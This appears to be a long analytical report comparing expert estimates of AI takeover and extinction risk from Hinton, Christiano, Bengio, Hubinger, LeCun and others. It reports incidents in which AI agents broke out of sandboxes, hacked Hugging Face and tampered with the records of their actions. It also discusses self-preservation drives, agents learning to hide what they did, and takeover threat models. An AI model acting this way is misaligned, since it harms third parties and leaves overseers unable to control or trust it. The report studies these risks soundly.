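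The distinction between AI taking control and human extinction matters most for the April 2025 interview. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives 10–20% as the risk that AI will eventually take control, which people might survive. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the same range for the chance of human extinction within 30 years. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) summarizes Hinton's August 2026 estimate as the chance that society will collapse.

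Some websites cite a Fortune article about Bengio as evidence that Hinton has cut the period to ten years. The article, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines with their own* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), has "within 10 years" in its headline. Bengio said that major risks could appear in five to ten years, but he didn't forecast extinction within ten.

The claim about Hinton has some basis, though. In September 2026 the BBC program *Newsnight* asked him about an Anthropic researcher's view that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton replied that 10% seemed a reasonable enough guess, although nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. He said he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in ten or less. These remarks come from 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report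 that relays Business Insider's reporting.

The same percentage is more alarming over a shorter period because the risk per year is higher. If the risk were constant from year to year, a 15% chance over 30 years would mean about 0.5% a year, while a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1% a year.

### How more than 50% becomes 10–20%

In a video recorded in 2024, Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He arrived at 10–20%, his all-things-considered view, by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

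Hinton didn't describe a formula, so this example is invented. Suppose his own estimate is 60% and four colleagues' estimates are 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.1%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all five | 15% |
| Half the weight on Hinton, half on the others' average | 32% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric average of the odds | 4% |

The last method converts each probability to odds, so 60% becomes 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.039 to 1, or just under 4%.

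The simple average depends mostly on the highest estimate. If the most skeptical colleague said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the simple average would still be 15%. The average of the odds would fall from 4% to 1%, which arguably gives one skeptic too much influence. Which method is better depends on how much each person knows and whether they are all relying on the same evidence.

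Averaging Hinton's 10–20% with skeptics' estimates counts the skeptics twice, because he has already adjusted his number for their views. His estimate before that adjustment is the better one to average, and it better reflects where he thinks his arguments lead. Other people's opinions are a good reason to doubt one's own conclusion, but a survey can collect them more systematically than Hinton can by thinking of people he knows.

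### Huang's attack

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, criticized Hinton's estimate on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in September 2026. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he said, adding that an estimate isn't scientific just because a scientist makes it. He also called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people away from college. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and cited the failed forecast about radiologists.

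Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, but he is right that Hinton didn't calculate the figure from data. Scribner notes that Hinton himself had told CNN the month before that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess".

In an interview with the *Guardian* in October, Hinton said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports him saying that a few years ago people found the idea of rogue agents communicating with one another far-fetched, "and it's all happened."

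The bus example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a 10% risk is too small to act on, but it doesn't answer Huang, who doubts that the risk is 10%. Hinton's position is also slightly awkward, because he said on *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the probability but that 1% would be a silly answer. He can rule out 1% only if his arguments about subgoals and control are fairly strong. A lack of data is no more evidence of safety than of danger, so Huang would need arguments against Hinton's to justify a number near zero.

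They disagree less about what companies should do. Huang told Klein that labs should shut down if they can't contain their experiments, and he supported outside safety auditors.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals still employ many radiologists.

In the July 2025 interview Hinton said he had been talking only about interpreting images, and had expected AI to read most scans within about five years, with radiologists checking the results. That prediction is milder than his original advice, which made little sense if hospitals were going to need nearly as many radiologists as before. He now thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", which would move the date to about 2031. He blamed the error partly on underestimating how conservative the medical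 profession is.

The forecast is fair evidence that Hinton can be overconfident, and that he can confuse what AI can do with what institutions will let it do. He has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Until shortly before March 2023 he expected general-purpose AI to take at least 20 years, and in December 2025 he said that progress since he left Google had been even faster than he had expected. Huang's claim that "all of his predictions have been wrong" goes too far.

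A few forecasts about technology can't show whether 10–20% is a good estimate for an event that has never happened. The radiologist episode is most relevant to how soon AI might become dangerous. If governments and companies are slow to hand over control, an AI that needs their cooperation may take longer to become dangerous, but one that can break into computer systems may not have to wait.

### Maternal instincts

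Hinton doubts that people can stay in charge of AI by force, so he wants it to care about them. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet the baby's needs largely direct what she does. Hinton considers this the one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. In GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that people won't be fully in control of much smarter systems, so they have to make those systems care more about people than about themselves.

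He hasn't explained in any detail how to do this. In July 2025 he called for international research institutes to work on training benevolent AI, and on making sure the most powerful systems are benevolent, so that those systems can restrain any that bad actors build. He has also said companies should choose training data the way parents choose books, since parents wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

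The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's maternal proposal when he made it, and called instead for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection has some force, because a good mother makes all the important decisions for her baby. A superintelligence that treated people the same way would be a benevolent ruler, and people would have lost control in the sense this report uses. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which people under such an AI might never do.

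Maternal care would also be technically hard to build into an AI. Nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal reliably, and "care about people" is harder to specify than most. The companies that would have to build it are also racing each other, which makes the problem worse if Hinton is right about competition. As Lichtenberg reports, he argues that rivalry between groups made people loyal to their own side and nasty to others, and that the race between AI companies will probably produce beings that aren't nice to us.

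Lichtenberg also describes a reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, who objects to Hinton talking about AIs as "beings". Marcus says that researchers are building interactive fiction that predicts the language of actual beings. He may well be right that the models have no experiences, but a chess program defends its queen without having any. The argument about subgoals depends on what an AI does, so Marcus's objection counts more against the word "maternal" than against the danger.

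### What he asked governments for in 2026

On September 16, 2026, Hinton spoke at a private Senate briefing on the dangers of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders convened the briefing and also scheduled the physicist Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Hinton told reporters afterward that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

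Hinton told the *Atlantic* that it had worked well to remind the senators that the Food and Drug Administration already makes sure medicines are safe. He said regulation should act like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he wanted independent evaluators to test AI models. He considered the companies' own calls for a slowdown better than nothing but not enough.

By then Hinton also supported some slowing of AI development, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* two days before the briefing. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can hack and to record each containment failure. In November Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, described him as firmly in favor of slowing everything down.

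Hinton thinks countries can cooperate on preventing an AI takeover, even if they compete on everything else, because none of them wants it to happen. He compares them to people in the same boat. The comparison fits takeover itself, but a government could agree about the danger and still think its rivals should be the ones to slow down.

### What he has said about takeoff speed

Hinton has talked much more about when superintelligence will arrive than about how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it. In the March 2023 interview, CBS asked whether it concerned him that AI could take off very quickly. He said "it does a bit", then estimated how many years away general-purpose AI was.

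In May 2026 Hinton described one way that AI could improve itself. A language model can reason from its beliefs to a new conclusion, and if that contradicts something else it believes, it can learn by resolving the contradiction. He thought models could become "hugely smarter" this way without much more data, as the Go program AlphaGo did once it started generating its own games. But he expected AI to match Einstein within about 20 years and probably not in the next few, which is much slower than foom.

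Hinton sounded more urgent by the autumn. He told the *Guardian* that people had only a couple of years to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating, and Kennedy reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to recursive self-improvement. Kennedy adds that superintelligence could then follow quickly, but as an explanation, not a quotation from Hinton.

Hinton's clearest statement on takeoff speed is in a paper by Chan and colleagues, which he co-authored with 21 other people. The paper presents it as a serious possibility, not as a forecast, that AI could compress years of progress into months or less, and says governments should prepare for this. Co-authors don't necessarily agree with every estimate in the paper. It is reasonable to count Hinton among those who take a fast takeoff seriously, but there is little sign that he expects one to take only hours or days.

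Hinton's case for the danger doesn't depend on foom. Networks could pool their knowledge, develop subgoals and end up beyond human control over 20 days or over 20 years, though people would have more time to respond if it took 20 years.

### Hinton and Yudkowsky compared

| | Hinton | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Takes an intelligence explosion seriously, but has mostly discussed arrival dates | Long expected foom, but says the danger doesn't depend on it |
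| **Subgoals** | Nearly any goal leads to seeking power and survival, but training might make AI care about people | Nearly any goal leads there, and present methods can't make AI care about people |
| **Confidence** | 10–20% in most interviews, and above 50% in his own view in 2024 | 99.5% on one occasion |
| **Policy** | Independent testing, regulation and a slowdown | A worldwide halt, enforced by military action if necessary |

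Hinton and Yudkowsky agree on the basic danger and that there might be no second try. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton told the *Guardian*. They differ most over whether anyone can make AI care about people in time. Hinton thinks it is possible and complains that companies put too little effort into it. Yudkowsky thinks researchers are so far from knowing how that more effort within a few years wouldn't be enough.

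Hinton and Yudkowsky differ in confidence partly because they treat disagreement differently. Hinton lowers his estimate of the risk because informed people think he is wrong, while Yudkowsky gives their opinions much less weight. Before adjusting for other people's opinions, their views are closer than their public estimates but still far apart. Hinton thinks disaster is more likely than not, and Yudkowsky thinks survival would take something like a miracle.

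Hinton and Yudkowsky differ less on policy than the table suggests. In October 2025 Hinton signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The halt Yudkowsky wants is also conditional, lasting only until people know how to build a safe superintelligence. But Hinton has doubted whether anyone can make a halt happen. In 2023 he said that stopping AI development might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries compete and because AI is so useful in fields such as medicine. Yudkowsky sees the same competition as the reason a treaty would need the threat of force behind it.

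## Where other leading researchers stand

Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger think there is a serious chance that AI will escape human control or kill everyone. Yann LeCun, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary engineering can keep AI under control. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI will try to gain power and whether people could stop it. The events of 2026 made Christiano much more worried but did not change LeCun's view.

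### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent about three years in AI research, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. The post passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

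According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. In an Axios interview, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but he feared the race would lead companies to cut corners.

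Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

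Gary Marcus, who thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy, still found the post useful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that Coxon is in a good position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but that some of his other claims are speculative or outside his expertise. That seems fair, since the episode is strong evidence that many people at these companies are sincerely afraid, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Anthropic probably attracts people who were already worried, because its founders left OpenAI and presented their new company as the more responsible one.

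### Bengio: a competitor to humanity

Bengio thinks the danger comes from giving very capable machines goals of their own. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that building a machine much smarter than humans, with the goal of preserving itself, would be like "creating a competitor to humanity". Such a machine could also manipulate people, since it would have learned from human language and behavior. He cites experiments in which AI systems forced to choose between their goals and a person's life sometimes chose their goals. Researchers set up those dilemmas deliberately, so the results show what AI might do in such a dilemma but not how often it would face one.

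He says that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. With eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, comparable to a world war. This is a good argument for precautions, and someone can accept it while finding Yudkowsky's 99.5% absurd. But it doesn't show that the risk is as high as 1%, or settle how much people should give up to reduce it.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, to build what he calls Scientist AI. This AI would try to understand the world and give honest answers, including about its own uncertainty, rather than pursue goals. It could also check the actions of other developers' systems.

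The main weakness of Bengio's design is that it would have to make a difference in a world full of agents, since companies make money from AI that gets things done. A safe AI at LawZero doesn't make an OpenAI agent any safer unless OpenAI uses it as a guard. Someone could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, then carrying out the answers. The design looks more promising as a guard, because a company could add it without giving up its own products.

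### Christiano: an explosion before alignment

In 2021, Christiano argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be gradual. He has since led AI safety work for the US government, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he gives two reasons for thinking the risk of losing control of AI is now acute.

The first is that AI may soon automate AI research, which he thinks could take from several months to several years. If the resulting feedback loop is strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

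Christiano is also worried about how companies train AI agents. Reinforcement learning teaches an agent to get as much reward as it can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it has done, if doing so leads to more reward. He thinks the 2026 incidents show that this is no longer just theoretical.

His public estimates rose quickly that autumn, though they aren't all estimates of the same thing.

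| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | 4% | Loss of control | One year |
| September 9 | 15% | Loss of control | Three years |
| November 10 | "A coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers go as fast as they can |
| November 10 | "Maybe 20 percent" | Death, enslavement or other serious disruption from misaligned AI | One year |
| November 16 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year |
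| November 16 | About one in three | Superintelligence | One year, if development doesn't slow |

The two estimates from November 10 come from a lecture in Toronto, which Wilkins describes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026). Gibbs reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026) that the speaker told the audience in the same lecture that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. The estimates from November 16 come from an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The 20% and 10% estimates are compatible because the 20% also covers people harmed by the "collateral damage" of AI misbehavior.

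Christiano's estimate of the chance of losing control of AI within a year still more than doubled in about two months. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His older forecasts make the change look even bigger. On an earlier episode of the same show, also called *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at only 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

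Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. But the timing makes it hard to keep calling this a slow takeoff, because if superintelligence arrived by late 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's definition requires. Christiano has moved a long way toward Yudkowsky on speed, although he still expects automated research to drive the process, as he did in 2021.

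Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. If a company slowed down for safety while its security was weak, a rival could steal its methods and get ahead. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems, and that fixing the problem might take six to 12 months. He admits that few people share his view.

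The weakest part of his case is the feedback loop. He calls the evidence for it "very uncertain", and the estimates of *r* support that judgment. If the loop fades, superintelligence within a year becomes much less likely, and most of the one-year risk disappears. He also says his percentages express his beliefs and don't come from a model that gives stable answers. Even so, one of the most careful critics of foom now thinks something close to it could happen within a year.

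Christiano is mostly forecasting a loss of control, which he thinks could kill most people but not necessarily everyone.

### Hubinger: no plan for superintelligence

Hubinger's estimate, by contrast, is about AI killing everyone. He has long studied how training can produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended, and in 2019 he was the lead author of a paper that introduced the term "inner alignment". His reasoning in September 2026 was that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and nobody yet knows how to align it.

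He didn't break the 10% down, but an invented example shows what it might involve. Suppose there is a 70% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 40% chance that it then takes over, and a 40% chance that the takeover kills everyone. Then

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 11%.

None of these numbers is outlandish, but the last one has the least evidence behind it, since an AI that took control might leave people alive. There may also be a plan in ten years, even though there is none today. Hubinger's statement is most persuasive as a report on the state of alignment research, because he leads that work at Anthropic and had little to gain by saying it was behind.

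### LeCun: intelligence without ambition

LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. He thinks people seek power over one another because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine would do so only if someone built that drive into it. He also thinks language models are a dead end and expects systems that plan with an internal model of the world to replace them. He thinks designers can build firm limits into those systems. After leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, he founded AMI Labs to pursue his own approach.

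Neither argument fully answers the case for danger. Hinton and Yudkowsky both point out that an AI doesn't need ambition to seek control if control helps it finish a task. The new designs would also have to arrive before language models become dangerous, and people would have to choose the built-in limits correctly, which is much of the alignment problem.

The incidents of 2026 didn't change Yann LeCun's mind. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames the break-in on badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test AI, and calls such incidents "totally preventable".

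Some security experts read the incidents similarly. Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents had generally been security incidents. He admits alignment looks much harder than his own work, but thinks better security may be a more attainable starting point. In July, Anthropic also described three break-ins by its Claude models mainly as operational failures, because the tests had been left connected to the internet by mistake. After finding a fourth in September, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

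LeCun is right that a better sandbox would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But if his explanation is correct, agents can attack another company while doing what they've been asked to do, so AI can be dangerous without any wish to dominate. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions, which nobody had asked them to do. Existing defenses may not hold against more capable systems. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that 10,000 agents working together will eventually "figure out a way".

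### Narayanan and Kapoor: AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They explicitly reject fast takeoff and expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, at a similarly manageable pace. After a method is invented, businesses still have to turn it into products, workers have to learn to use them, and regulators have to approve the riskiest uses.

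Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea. They argue that people owe their power to tools rather than raw intelligence, so a more intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be more powerful. They would control AI with methods engineers already know: auditing, monitoring, automatic shutoffs, and giving each system only the access it needs. They would rather make society resilient to accidents than restrict AI to a few companies, because that restriction would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

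This is a more complete alternative than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on a new kind of AI. In the November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled. Believers in fast takeoff have to account for that slowdown, and this view offers slow adoption as one possible explanation.

However, an intelligence explosion could happen inside a single company. Anthropic can use its latest model for research before hospitals or banks adopt it, and an AI that escaped from a laboratory could act before then too. Slow diffusion would so protect workers from sudden upheaval better than it would protect humanity from a takeover. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes both slow diffusion and the idea that control without alignment is enough.

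The essay predates the break-ins of 2026, which offer evidence both for and against its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls such as sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI's failed. They could reasonably answer that OpenAI used the right methods badly. But their argument then depends on companies using those methods well while racing each other, and Coxon said he had stopped trusting them to do that.

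Some of the disagreement should be testable within a few years. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint piece with people who expect superintelligence much sooner, predicts that AI will reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but, unless strong general AI arrives first, will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If AI is reliably running whole businesses by then, the "normal technology" view will be hard to defend.

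Researchers who doubt a fast takeoff don't always dismiss it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, debates Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think the world needs a plan. They also disagree about how such an AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice.

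### Executives and their interests

The most widely quoted numbers often come from executives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios. Amodei's phrase covers much more than extinction. Jensen Huang rejects such estimates. Executives can see systems that outsiders can't, but they also have to keep investors, customers and governments happy, so it makes little sense to count their statements as three more expert opinions.

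Critics say that warnings of extinction are a form of advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before a planned stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some people saw the post as "fear marketing". LeCun thinks the warnings are bad for business and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He blames them on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has long worried about AI, and says that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push.

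The advertising theory fits Coxon poorly. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he still has equity in OpenAI that could lose value if governments act on his warning.

Christiano's position is more awkward because he sits on OpenAI's board. He says he owns no OpenAI equity, but Wilkins asks why anyone with his fears would take the seat. A commenter under his statement argued that the role would keep him from speaking honestly about AI companies. But two months after joining, he publicly called on OpenAI and its rivals to stop work on their algorithms, saying he was speaking as a private citizen. His committee oversees safety at OpenAI and has formal authority to halt the release of a model, so he may be able to do more there than from outside.

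People who play down the risk can have financial motives too. Huang was running Nvidia when he attacked Hinton's estimate, and a slowdown could leave the company with unsold chips. LeCun's company benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Bengio's nonprofit, on the other hand, depends on donors who think AI is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor have no obvious financial stake, though anyone known for a view has a reason to keep defending it. These interests are a good reason to check people's arguments carefully, but they can't show which arguments are wrong.

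### What joint statements prove

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't mention takeoff speed, and it gives no probability of extinction, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it.

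The October 2026 letter from about 400 scientists is even weaker evidence of their views on extinction, because it asks for international standards for containing AI models that can hack. Someone could support such standards simply because of LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes. In August 2026, Trail of Bits and HackerOne joined Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations in signing a letter on cyberdefense, without agreeing on whether AI might kill everyone.

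Two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award have signed such statements, so concern about AI is not a fringe belief. But a list of names can't show how common the concern is. That takes a survey that also reaches people who wouldn't have signed. If 10,000 scientists could have signed the October letter, 400 would be 4% of them, and the rest may have disagreed, been too busy or never heard of it.

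## Who counts as an expert on these questions

Anyone surveying expert opinion must first decide who counts as an expert. This is easy for bridges, because engineers have built many of them and know why some collapsed. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who claims expertise on takeoff speed or extinction has to base that claim on related knowledge.

### Four kinds of expertise

| Expertise | Use on takeoff speed | Use on extinction |
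|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems | Knowing what makes models better and what holds research up | Knowing how training shapes behavior, though only in present systems |
| Studying AI safety | Measuring what models can do and how fast that changes | Knowing the arguments, and how present models misbehave |
| Forecasting | Turning mixed evidence into probabilities | The same skill, with almost no past cases to apply it to |
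| Knowing a neighboring field | Economists know how fast new technology raises output | Biologists and security specialists can judge particular steps, such as an engineered pandemic |

Developers are best placed to judge takeoff speed, because *r* depends on things they work with daily, such as how long training takes and whether small experiments predict large ones. But they disagree with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked, reports that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. On extinction, developers know something about whether an AI's makers can choose its goals, but writing better training algorithms doesn't teach them whether a superintelligence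 could defeat humanity or would want to.

Safety researchers have thought about these questions the most. But few people take up the subject unless it already worries them, so the researchers' average estimate of the risk would probably be high even if the arguments for it were poor.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* illustrates how forecasters work. The institute had asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster, read the prize's rules and found that the organizers wait at least two years after a solution appears, so he gave only a 2% probability for 2027. For later dates, the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that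 the company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether to believe him. A good generalist is probably better than most people at judging such claims, but still has to choose which experts to believe.

Economists know how slowly factories, laws and habits have adapted to earlier inventions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI could outdo people at most mental and physical tasks and finish years of research in months or even days. They still forecast US growth of only 3.5% a year. At that rate the economy would double in about 20 years, compared with four years in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The economists may be right about adoption, but they are relying on the history of inventions that couldn't design their own successors, as AI might.

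Other participants work in fields further from AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander, a psychiatrist, attacked Pinker's public writing on why AI might not be so dangerous. Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Their fields help explain why people seek power, which is relevant to LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, but both fields have studied only minds that evolved.

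Forecasts on nearer-term questions vary little by profession. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which launched a monthly panel of AI forecasts, found no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Karger and colleagues likewise found more disagreement within their groups than between them. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is much wider on extinction.

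### Feedback

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, draw on research into when expert judgment is reliable. Experts tend to do well on tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback, and badly on unique problems with no feedback. A doctor who reads scans can learn from later test results, but most people who predicted human-level AI in the 20th century never learned how far off they were.

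Forecasters now get some feedback on takeoff speed, because every few months they can check their predictions of how fast models will improve, but they get none on extinction. Expertise should therefore count for more on takeoff speed, and someone who has earned trust on that question hasn't automatically earned it on extinction.

### Where Yudkowsky and Hinton fall

Hinton is among the most accomplished builders of neural networks, and that experience bears directly on his claim that networks can pool what they learn. His claims about subgoals and control belong to AI safety, which became his main subject only in 2023. His forecasting record is mixed.

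Yudkowsky is harder to classify, but he is an expert if studying AI safety counts as expertise. According to Transformer's review of his book, he set out to build a human-level AI himself, then decided that it could be deadly and turned to making AI safe. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls him the founder of AI safety, with over twenty years in the field, even though the book disappointed the reviewer.

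The case against counting Yudkowsky as an expert is that he has no degree, hasn't built a modern AI system, and formed his main ideas before deep learning took over. He has also been wrong about human extinction before. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that he once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that his book offers less evidence for the claim in its title than readers would expect. They have a stake in the dispute because they run an AI company that critics accuse of endangering the world, but readers can check the complaint against the book.

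Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that no credential covers the question. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research on learning systems, not that they can predict what a mind far beyond ours would do. Hinton and Bengio have top credentials in the field, and they came to share much of his worry years later. Shariatmadari also notes in Yudkowsky's favor that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

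This is a good reply to people who won't read the argument because of who wrote it, but if nobody has the relevant credential, nobody should take Yudkowsky's word for it either. Armstrong and Sotala (Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute) suggest judging a non-expert's prediction as if it came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, and giving it no leeway where a premise is weak. Yudkowsky's case that alignment is unsolved and dangerous holds up under this test, but his near-certainty of extinction doesn't, because only trust in his judgment could fill the gaps between the premises.

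### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Credentials in AI don't guarantee familiarity with the arguments about extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. The published percentages imply that only about eight were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

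The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch off any that misbehave, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement and each group's average answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

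| Statement | Agreed | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

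The finding that 77% think researchers should be concerned (Field's abstract gives 78%) shows less agreement than it seems to. Since 43% think people overstate the risks, at least 20% must hold both views. The two are consistent, because even a small risk can deserve concern. The statement about concern also doesn't mention extinction.

### Does learning about the danger make people worry?

Many respondents knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the technical name for the argument about subgoals that Hinton and MIRI both make. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which overstates how many had never heard of it.

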